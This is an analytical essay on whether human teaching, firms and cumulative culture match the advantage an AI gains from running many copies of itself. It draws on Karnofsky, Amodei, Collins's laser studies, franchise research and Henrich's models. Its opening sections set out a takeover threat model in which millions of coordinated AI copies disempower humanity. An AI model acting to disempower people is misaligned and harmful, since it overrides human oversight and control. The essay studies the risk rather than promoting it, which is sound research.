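# Do human institutions already match the advantage AI would gain from running many copies?

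## The claim that humans already have the benefits of copying

A trained artificial intelligence system, or model, is a file of numbers called weights. Its developers use a great deal of computing power over several months to adjust the weights until a computer that loads them can write, program or plan. Any suitable computer can then run the same model by loading the same weights, without repeating the training. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. A chatbot that serves millions of people in one afternoon uses a great many instances of one model. An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a search engine.

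Human ability can't be copied the way an AI model can. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its best one must hire someone who took a decade or more to train. One argument that advanced AI is dangerous starts from the premise that a single capable model could become a workforce of millions almost overnight. Others reply that humanity has long had the benefits of copying, because people train successors, staff organisations and work side by side by the billion.

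### The argument from copying

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky makes the argument without assuming superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky supposes a system that can do more or less what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system costs far more than running it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers used for it, and could use them to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to fit more copies onto each one. If that many copies with those skills set out to disempower people, Karnofsky thinks civilisation would be in serious trouble, even if none of them were cleverer than a clever human. Karnofsky assumes that the copies would act together, to see what would follow.

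In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and can run as millions of instances on the resources used to train it. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Karnofsky's version isolates the number of copies, so it is the better test of a reply about copying. An objection to number alone would not address the intelligence and speed of Amodei's AI.

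The same reasoning appears in discussions unrelated to takeover. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of computer systems that have experiences, lists reasons why the population of such systems might grow quickly. One is that whoever has enough computing power to create one digital mind will probably have enough to create many. Another is that duplication would be cheap.

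### The reply in premises

In its full form the reply has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans reproduce skill. Through teaching, and through institutions (lasting arrangements such as firms, schools, states and sciences), they keep producing people who can do what earlier people could do.
2. Human parallel work, in which many people do different parts of a job at the same time, brings the same benefits as AI copies would bring.
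3. AI copies meet the same limits as human groups. Some work does not split into parts, and every group pays a coordination cost, the time and effort that go into dividing work, communicating and resolving conflicts.

Therefore copying is not a distinctive AI advantage.

The conclusion holds only if people can teach as quickly as a model can be copied, gain as much from numbers as copies do, and keep gaining up to the same group size. If human and AI teams of a thousand performed equally well and became unwieldy at the same size, but teaching was slow, the AI team could exist by this evening while the human team would take twenty years to raise and train. Copying would then be a distinctive advantage in any contest where time matters. If people could teach perfectly and instantly, but copies of one model gained something from their numbers that people do not, perhaps because one copy's discovery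 could pass whole to the rest, a thousand copies would accomplish more than a thousand people. And if people had every benefit of numbers until meetings and misunderstandings cancelled the gain, but groups of copies could grow past that point, human groups would match AI groups only while they were small.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the premises are about kind or degree. If they mean only that people have something of the same kind, they are plainly true, and nobody who worries about AI copies denies that schools exist or that firms have employees. The conclusion is then nearly empty, like the observation that scribes and printing presses both reproduce books. The premises undercut Karnofsky's argument only if they hold in degree. People would have to reproduce skill about as quickly, cheaply and faithfully as a computer loads a file, and groups of copies would have to run into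 trouble at about the same size as firms and armies do. Those are claims about quantities, and someone could reasonably accept one and reject another.

Even if the reply succeeded completely, it would show only that AI gains nothing new from running many copies. It would not address any advantages in speed or intelligence. If the reply failed, copying would be a real advantage, but showing that it is dangerous would require a further argument about what AI systems would do with it.

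### Four things that "copying" can mean

The claim is appealing partly because the word "copying" covers at least four things: a new body or machine, the same skill, the same memories, and the same aims. A process can produce any one of these without the others.

| | New body or machine | Same skill | Same memories | Same aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apprentice | No, the person already exists | Largely, after years | No | Only as far as pay and loyalty reach |
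| Franchise branch | Yes, new premises and staff | Whatever fits into the manual and the training course | Written records only | Partly, through the contract |
| Second instance of a model | A new process, which needs a free machine | Yes, at once | All that training put there; later experience only if someone copies it too | Yes at the start |

An identical twin is the closest thing in nature to a duplicate of a person, but is almost useless as a copy of a worker, because a surgeon's twin shares the surgeon's genes without having the training to operate. An apprenticeship does transfer skill to another person, but slowly and with losses, and the apprentice keeps their own ambitions, which may include starting a competing business. A franchise is closer to copying software than either, since the first restaurant gives the second a mostly written system of recipes, layouts and procedures.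 However, the second restaurant doesn't get whatever the first manager knew but never wrote down. Its owner also wants their own restaurant to profit, and the contract can only partly align that interest with the chain's.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital intelligence. It distinguishes copying a system's code, which it likens to DNA, from copying its memory state, which it likens to a lifetime's experience. A digital copy can have both, whereas the surgeon's twin shares only the DNA.

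In present language models, what the model learned in training is stored in the weights, so every instance has all of it from the start. What an instance has found out since it started, such as what it read in documents and which approaches failed, is in its working text and notes, and a new instance lacks this unless somebody copies it over. A new instance that starts from the weights alone is therefore closer to a colleague with exactly the same education than to a continuation of an earlier one.

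Copies also start with the same aims. Carl Shulman, writing about emulations (hypothetical programs that would reproduce a particular person's brain), observes that copies of a saved emulation would begin with its motives, loyalties and dispositions. These might diverge as the copies had different experiences, and Shulman considers a drastic remedy in which the copies consent to deletion after a limited time. Instances of a language model also start with the same dispositions from training, but two users can give two instances opposite instructions right away.

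Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a middle view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They accept that running another instance of a model differs from educating another human expert, since nobody has to repeat the training. But they warn against assuming that the instance has an expert's judgment, experience or responsibilities. A copy is no more skilled than the original. They also point out that useful work may depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions, which don't come with the weights.

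Humans collectively have ways of getting all four things. Birth supplies bodies, schools supply skill, archives supply something like memory, and wages, law and loyalty bring aims roughly into line. But these are separate processes, and each takes its own time and resources, while loading a file onto an available machine delivers the skill, the memory from training and the starting aims together. A defender of the reply can fairly cite each human process, but would find it much harder to name one that supplies all four, and the premise about teaching covers only skill.

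### Copying, parallel work and collaboration

Copying is a way of getting workers, parallel work is a way of arranging tasks, and collaboration is workers using one another's results. Each can occur without the other two. A laboratory can store a copy of a model as a backup and never run it. A thousand examiners marking a thousand scripts work in parallel, but they trained at different schools and hardly need to speak to one another. An author and an editor who pass a draft back and forth are collaborating, but their work is serial, since each step needs the result of the one before. Amodei's definition allows the millions of instances to act independently on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues would.

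Some of the best support for this claim comes from serial work, where each step depends on the one before. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI, notes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, since "speed does not parallelize". The entry uses this point to show how corporations fall short of a superintelligence, but it applies just as well to copies. A thousand instances thinking at human speed will finish a chain of dependent steps no sooner than one will. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one, depending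 on how much they differed and whether they found a clever way to complement each other.

More copies may not help with some other tasks, for less obvious reasons. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay on the thesis of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a system introspecting on its own goals as something that a vast number of parallel copies might not help with. The essay also cautions against relying too much on the difference between one AI and many. Developers already run parallel instances on a single problem, and from outside it makes little difference whether one process or a thousand produces the answer.

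Confusing the three ideas misleads both camps. Billions of people can work in parallel because there are many of them and they have divided up their tasks, even if each took twenty years to produce. A company that can run a million copies has a large supply of workers, but how much they would get done is still an open question. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of copies is an inadequate measure of capability, because the copies need memory, energy and communication to work at all, and may coordinate unreliably even then.

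### Who holds the claim

Defenders of parts of the reply are easier to find than defenders of the whole. In the lecture outline *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) holds that humanity's collective brain is already a superintelligence and that nobody needs to build one: "We have it. It is us." This is a strong form of the reply's claim about humans, but AI copies could still do better even if it is entirely right.

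AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* is more cautious. The research group treats human organisations as historical examples of intelligences that routinely outperform individuals. From a preliminary look at the evidence, it reports that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence in head-to-head contests. This supports the idea that people gain from working in groups, but it doesn't establish how their gains compare with those AI would get from running many copies.

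The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, which catalogues arguments against worrying about existential risk from artificial superintelligence, includes a bolder version of the claim. Some of its "How-skeptics", who think a superintelligence could not take over the world, believe that humanity's population or diversity would prevail. They hold that however smart a single AI became, "no amount of duplicates/variants could become smarter than all humanity combined".

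This claim differs from the reply, although people often make both. It compares the total abilities of AI copies and humanity, so someone could think copying is an enormous and distinctive advantage, reject the premise about teaching, and still believe that copies could not match humanity as a whole. The words "no amount" also make it a very strong claim. The size of the human population cannot support it, since the number of copies has no fixed ceiling and grows with the supply of computers. Its defenders need a reason why the gains from further copies would level off below humanity's total, perhaps because copies lack the variety of people, or because the difficulty of coordinating them outweighs the gains. So the taxonomy's entry depends on something like the premise about shared limits, in a more demanding form than the reply requires.

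It is unclear how many people believe this claim. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll in which 34% of those who put the existential risk from AI below 1% said they did not think AI would be able to defeat humanity. Some of them may have been thinking of humanity's numbers or diversity, and others of being able to switch AI off.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) comes close to making the reply. Grace locates human power in society more than in individual brains, and concludes that an AI is unlikely to achieve what societies achieve unless it is itself the size of a society. She also replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the usual case for AI risk and notes that the argument would then make corporations an existential threat, which people do not generally take them to be. But her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people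 at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which conflicts with the premise about shared limits. Her point about size could also be used against the reply, because running a great many copies is the obvious way for an AI to become the size of a society.

### What would count as outdoing human institutions

Some of this disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's chapter, which distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves as more are added or they are better organised. Copying is most relevant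 to the collective form, which is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually lead to the others, so a large enough collective might build a speed or quality superintelligence.

Humanity is not a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom requires that the system's performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Firms, governments and sciences are current cognitive systems, so they cannot meet this condition, however well they work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accordingly describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence that come closest to collective superintelligence without reaching it. DeLong and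 Bostrom therefore need not disagree about any fact. The claim that humans are already a collective superintelligence is false by Bostrom's definition and nearly true by definition in DeLong's usage. Neither usage settles how a million copies of an AI would compare with a million employees.

Genewein and colleagues come closer to a measurement by defining levels of AI against human performance. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks in virtually all domains. Their definition allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so they don't have to say where an individual ends and a collective begins.

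Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform groups like this, and do the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could in theory match an ASI at anything by first building one and giving it the problem, so no system would ever count as superintelligent. They also consider calling a system an ASI when it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans, but they set that definition aside, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

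Their standard assumes human institutions that work better than most real ones, since few groups of thirty thousand experts are well coordinated. Running many copies would not be enough to meet it. Thirty thousand people working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. If the problem could be divided perfectly, 300,000 instances, each as good and as fast as one of the experts, could finish it in a year. But an AGI matches the median person, who is not an expert in most fields. And if the problem includes two years of steps that must be done in sequence at human pace, it takes at least two years however many instances work on it. To finish it in one year, the copies would also have to work faster than the people they replace.

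The taxonomy's bar is much higher. Tens of thousands of experts are a tiny fraction of eight billion people, so a system could count as an ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition and still fall well short of all humanity combined. Anyone who claims that copies could or could not outdo "human institutions" has to specify whether that means one large corporation or all of humanity.

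## Copying a trained worker or an organisation

Teaching reproduces skill, which is why hospitals still have surgeons even though every surgeon who operated in 1850 is dead. To match AI copying, teaching would have to do this about as quickly, cheaply and faithfully as a computer loads a file. People would also need some counterpart to storage, because a developer can leave a model on a disk for years and then start it again unchanged.

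### Skill that does not fit on paper

Part of any skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot fully write down. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) looked for it among laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by checking whether its laser worked.

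Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed and led to more visits. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

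The people with working lasers often didn't know what made them work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible, but another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that builders at the time thought insignificant.

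Tacit knowledge does not explain all of this. The universities were rivals, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Researchers also wrote the early articles mainly to show that they had done the work first. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. When Collins wrote, nobody yet knew whether that attempt would succeed.

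Some delays are much longer. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

These were new techniques that few people had ever taught. A medical school or a programming course passes on an established craft and has had generations to improve its lessons, so it should lose less of it. But the laser builders show that people who can repeat something in a few days may not be able to teach someone else to do it in a few days.

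### Practices that stay put inside a firm

Good practices can fail to spread even within one company, where rivalry ought to matter less. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports that comparable units of the same firm often differ twofold in performance, and sometimes as much as tenfold. To learn why good practices don't spread, Szulanski collected 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to transfer a practice within eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The questionnaires went to the unit that already had the practice, the unit meant to adopt it, and a third party.

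Szulanski estimated how much each of nine possible barriers contributed to the difficulty of transferring a practice between units. The receiving unit's lack of the background knowledge it needed to use the practice had the largest weight, 0.53. Uncertainty about why the practice worked had a weight of 0.34, and a distant or laborious relationship between the units had a weight of 0.33. Managers tend to blame motivation, believing that units hoard what they know or reject ideas because they came from elsewhere. The receiving unit's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 and the source's only 0.05, though the sample was too small to estimate any but the three largest weights reliably.

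The results are correlations, and they don't show how often transfers fail, because Szulanski asked the companies to prefer transfers that showed signs of difficulty, and abandoned transfers were hard to find. Still, if the weights are even roughly right, a firm cannot solve the problem just by paying its units to share. It also has to work out what the receiving unit needs to learn and teach it.

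### Copying everything, including the paint

One way around that last difficulty is to copy everything. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, a former chairman of Intel, recalls that the chipmaker had about six big plants nominally running the same technology. Each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes, and moving a product between plants was almost impossible. Barrett called together 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that all the factories would become identical. When one asked whether they would get to vote, he said yes, but gave himself 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

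According to Barrett, every Intel factory then had the same equipment and recipe, down to the same paint and floor tiles, and products moved easily between them. Intel didn't have to know whether details like the paint mattered. But engineers lost the freedom to improve things locally, which Barrett says "drives a lot of our people nuts". The method also copied only the plant and its procedures, so Intel still had to find and train the people for each factory.

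Franchise chains copy on a larger scale. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, count more than 60 industries in which companies grow by opening large numbers of similar outlets. In *Reproducing knowledge* (2012), they and two colleagues tested whether outlets do better when they copy closely. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, an early version of that study followed nearly 2,500 outlets of an American office-supply and photocopying chain, all opened between 1991 and 2001. Only 111 closed in that time, which is a good record for a copying process, although outlets that opened late in the period had little time to fail.

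The chain's headquarters specified what share of sales should come from each of 12 standard products, ranging from 36% to 2%. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that an outlet one standard deviation away from this mix was twice as likely to fail, after the researchers controlled for its size, growth and nearby competitors. They had no profit figures, so they could not say whether the outlets closest to the mix were also the most profitable.

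Robert Jensen, one of the researchers, also studied the chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 23 countries. The company sold the rights to each country and gave the buyers a 52-week plan with 335 steps for building a network of stores. BYU News' *When innovation hurts* reports that buyers followed about half of the steps on average, and that those who followed the whole plan could expect 163 more stores after eight years. Jensen's explanation is close to what Collins found among the laser builders: "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important". Perhaps, though, diligent people are more likely both to follow plans and to open stores. The buyer for Canada doubted that the American model suited the country, but copied it exactly for four years before changing anything. The Canadian network became the company's second largest.

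Faithful copying of an organisation is therefore possible, but people with money at stake still achieve only about half of it. Copying also gets harder when a chain grows fast. In *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, Ringov, Asija and colleagues (2026) used ten years of monthly data on thousands of outlets of a very large American chain. In areas where the chain opened new outlets faster, its existing outlets followed the required routines less closely, because the same area managers had to launch the new outlets and inspect the old ones. Experience reduced the effect. Ringov and colleagues cite a district manager at the restaurant chain Hardee's who estimated that opening a single restaurant took over half her time for several weeks. Starting another instance of a model may use up a machine, but it doesn't affect the skill of the instances already running.

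### Why the best firms have not replaced the rest

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. If they could, nearly all of today's businesses might descend from one superbly run firm of fifty years ago. Branwen answers that corporations vary and compete, as living things do, but cannot replicate themselves because they are made of people, who are not interchangeable parts. A corporation may not even be able to "replicate" itself from one decade to the next, which would explain why corporations age.

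McDonald's is only an apparent counterexample, because the chain copies outlets, which are simple enough to run largely from a manual, while the head office that wrote the manual remains a single organisation. Branwen's explanation for the absence of a single dominant firm is also not the only one. Even if firms could copy themselves perfectly, competition law, imitation by rivals and market changes that make old strengths irrelevant would all help to keep one firm from taking over. The absence of a dominant firm is therefore weaker evidence about copying than the studies of actual transfers.

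Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* uses Branwen's question to argue that firms staffed by AI would be different. If AI could do basically anything a person can, Google could have a million equivalents of Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Because training costs would be spread over all the copies, a developer could afford to give the original far more education than any human gets, such as a doctorate in every relevant field. Copies of the chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way. He also predicts that copies will merge what they learn and will not pursue private interests at the firm's expense, but neither follows from an AI being easy to copy.

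A copy of an AI keeps all of the AI's know-how, including tacit knowledge that nobody could write down. This does not mean that the AI has Jeff Dean's tacit knowledge. Somebody must first train a system that has it. If documents alone could not teach a physicist to build a laser, they may not be enough to teach a model either, and it may have to practise. But once one system has learned the skill, every copy has it too, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it separately.

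Patel's most original claim is that whole teams could be copied. If a small group has worked well together, as the early staff of SpaceX did, a firm could set a thousand copies of it to work on a thousand projects. Neither Intel nor McDonald's can do anything like this. As Szulanski notes, a practice often resides partly in working relationships, so a company that hires away one star leaves much of it behind. Copying every member with their memories of working together would keep those relationships. But it would not copy the group's circumstances, and Patel's examples are all groups famous for their success. Some of that success may have come from luck and timing.

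### What the computer duplicates

Starting another instance of a language model takes two steps, with an optional third.

1. **Weights.** A machine loads the file into the memory of its processors. Every number arrives unchanged, and the operator can check this by comparing the files. One loaded set of weights can serve many instances at the same time, so a thousand instances do not need a thousand sets.
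2. **Instructions.** The operator supplies a text that describes the job, the rules and the available tools, along with any accounts and permissions.
3. **Work so far, if wanted.** The operator can also copy the earlier instance's working text and notes, so that the new one carries on from the same point.

This is Intel's method applied to a worker. The laser builders and the franchisees had trouble because they were uncertain which details mattered. Nobody can explain what most of the numbers in the file contribute either, but that makes no difference here because the computer copies all of them. The instances start with the same abilities, though they may still behave differently. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two instances given the same text can write different programs.

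What Genewein and colleagues call "lossless replication" also lets an operator back up an AI system and restore it later, or halt an instance and resume it when there is work to do. They point out that a developer could train one specialist instance on a large amount of recorded experience, run many copies of it while demand lasts, and then halt the extra copies without permanently losing anything. By contrast, a company that sends a team of engineers home for two years will not get the same team back, because some will have found other jobs and the rest will have forgotten some of what they knew.

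### Restarting a mind at its best

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how saving a worker's state could raise output if the worker were an emulated human brain. People get tired, distracted and bored, so their average output is well below their best. An emulation's owner could save its state at regular intervals and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it finish, delete it, and give the computing power to a fresh copy for the next task. Each task would then go to a rested worker at peak concentration.

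Some jobs take longer than the peak lasts, perhaps because the worker must first read a long file. Shulman suggests letting one copy learn the material, taking a new snapshot, and starting further copies from that snapshot to do short pieces of the job. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on anything a worker can do quickly, for example in under an hour. It would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and it would run smoothly only if they were willing to be deleted.

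Language models do not need sleep, so the peak matters less for them. The second snapshot is more useful. An operator can save an instance that has spent hours reading a large program but has not yet filled its working text with failed attempts, then start every later task from that saved state.

### Adding 1,000 engineers

Suppose a company wants the work of 1,000 additional experienced software engineers on a project for a year, and an instance of some AI model could do this work as well as a good engineer. This assumes a lot about the model's ability, but it limits the comparison to copying.

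If the company can hire 20 engineers a week, it needs 50 weeks to hire all 1,000. If each then takes three months to learn the project, the last of them is fully useful more than 14 months after the start. If each also takes up 50 hours of a colleague's time with questions, that comes to 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one engineer's work. And the company has only moved these engineers from other employers. To add 1,000 experienced engineers to the world's supply, somebody has to educate 1,000 students and wait for them to gain experience.

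With a model, the company could start one instance, have it read the code and documents, and have staff spend the same 50 hours correcting its misunderstandings. The company would then save that instance's working text and notes and start the other 999 from them. Because the induction happens only once, all 1,000 could be at work within a week or two, as long as the company can rent enough machines. If other customers have rented them all, it would have to wait or outbid someone, as it would for scarce engineers.

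The cost comparison is less one-sided. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year with overheads and works 2,000 hours, an hour of work costs $100, and 1,000 engineers cost $200 million a year. The instances are cheaper if they can do an engineer's hour of work for less than $100. Their cost today depends on the model, how much text it processes to reach an answer, and how often someone has to discard the answer, so the table below uses three possible prices.

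Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient methods cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. The prices developers charge for AI that reaches a given test score have fallen faster, by an average of 13-fold a year in one estimate they cite.

| Price today of one engineer-hour of AI work | Bill for 1,000 engineers' work for a year | A year later, after a fourfold fall | A year later, after a 13-fold fall |
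|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $50 million | $12.5 million | $3.8 million |
| $100 | $200 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| $400 | $800 million | $200 million | $62 million |

At $400 an hour, the instances cost four times as much as the engineers this year. After a fourfold fall in price they would cost the same as the engineers, and after another they would cost a quarter as much. Genewein and colleagues calculate that at this rate a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Wages do not fall this fast. But companies may not keep all of the saving. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced models may need much more computing power, and that competition may force companies to use them. The comparison also relies on a test score, which is an imperfect measure of a year of engineering.

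The table leaves out training, which the developer pays for once, while a society pays for the education of every engineer separately.

Different figures for wages or recruitment would change the date at which AI instances become cheaper than human workers, but would have little effect on the comparison of speed, copying accuracy and storage. Humans already reproduce skill, as AI would, but they are far behind on those three measures.

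### What copying leaves out

A new instance that starts from the weights alone has to learn about the project, but a new employee does too, so this does little to help the human side of the comparison. The saved state in the example solves much of the problem, but every instance then has to carry a long text through its work, which adds to the cost. The saved state also can't supply context that the first instance never encountered. If only one salesperson knows why a client rejected the last design, none of 1,000 copies will know the reason until someone asks.

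Copying also adds no skill, whereas some students surpass their teachers. But copying could make it easier to find better ways of teaching. Shulman suggests giving thousands or millions of copies of one emulation different lessons, testing them all, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. A school cannot run that experiment properly, because its pupils differ from the start and it cannot return a pupil to the first day of term to try another method. The procedure depends on a good test, and it would improve only what the test measured.

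Human schooling also produces variety. Two students on the same course come away with different knowledge and habits, and by the time they are experienced engineers they have made different mistakes and worked for different employers. A company that wants uniform work has to suppress those differences, as Barrett did at Intel. But when a company is stuck on a problem, a few dozen people with different backgrounds could be worth more to it than another thousand copies of the engineer who got stuck.

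## Passing on what one member has learned

A thousand copies of an engineer start out knowing the same things, but one of them might then find out why the payment system crashes on the last day of the month. Whether that discovery helps the whole group depends on how well its members pass on what they learn. The best evidence for defenders of human institutions is that people share and store discoveries far better than any other animal does.

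### A genius without a society

Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to the ability to pass on what they learn, and much less to individual intelligence. She concludes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "nearly nothing". To illustrate this, she imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks made on other continents. Most of Bob's comforts came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with far more people, through banks and the internet, while Alice might get an occasional meeting of several tribes.

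She adds that today's geniuses live much like everyone else. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited the mathematician John von Neumann.

Anthropologists call the process behind Bob's comforts cumulative culture. Each generation learns skills from the last, changes a few of them and teaches the result, until people collectively know more than any one person could invent. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. They argue that most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognized the importance of the accident only because he already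 knew the rubber trade's problems.

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the pace of innovation depends largely on how many people each learner can learn from, how accurately learners copy, and how much learners' results vary. Copies of an AI differ from people on all three.

### How a population can lose a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) had already put these quantities into a formula to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had used some of the missing tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none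 from the last 3,500 years.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. The typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. Learners also differ from one another by an amount β, so a lucky few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. If N people are learning the skill, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

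Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is what imperfect copying loses. The second is what the group gains from having many learners and following the best, and it grows with N because a larger group is likelier to include someone exceptional. The skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577).

A skill for which α is eight times β needs about 1,670 learners to keep the average skill level from falling. With 4,000 learners, the average rises by 0.87β in each generation. With 1,000, it falls by 0.52β, until people are left with a simpler version they can maintain. If α is only five times β, 84 learners are enough. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills and keep its easy ones. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were learning any one skill, after leaving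 out children and allowing for men and women doing different work.

Henrich rejects the explanation that Tasmanians simply had no use for the missing tools. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place with similar food and had fishing nets, sewn clothes and bows. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

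### Do more people mean better tools?

One island's history cannot establish a general rule. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups at about the time of European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, and a baited crab trap had 16. Islands with small populations had simpler equipment. According to Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*, Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had far more kinds of tool than Malekula, with 1,100, and its tools had about twice as many parts.

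Contact with other islands mattered too. Ridley reports that Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 kinds of tool, with an average of five parts. The remote Santa Cruz group had almost as many people but only 24 kinds of tool, with an average of four parts. Ten island groups are a small sample, but the pattern fits the prediction of Henrich's model.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the evidence. The model's result depends on learners picking out the best person to copy. If children learn only from their parents, or everyone copies the commonest method, a larger population gains no advantage in skill, and Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from parents. In Tasmania, they argue, bone points are the only artefact that people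 are known to have stopped making. A bone point is also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder. (Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women towed by swimming alongside.)

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two supported the link with population, Kline and Boyd's study and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. The second covers 40 small farming and herding groups, among which population accounts for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. Neither study controlled for specialisation. Larger societies have more full-time smiths and carpenters, whose extra practice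 could explain the more complicated tools even if a larger population did nothing to improve copying.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model doesn't need everyone to copy the most skilled person. If learners copy that person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the number of people needed to sustain it stays the same. A larger population stops being an advantage only if everyone learns solely from their parents, and they cite foragers who learn first from a parent and later from a great hunter. They also object that several of the negative studies used census figures for peoples who were in constant contact with their neighbours, when the population that matters is the one that shares information.

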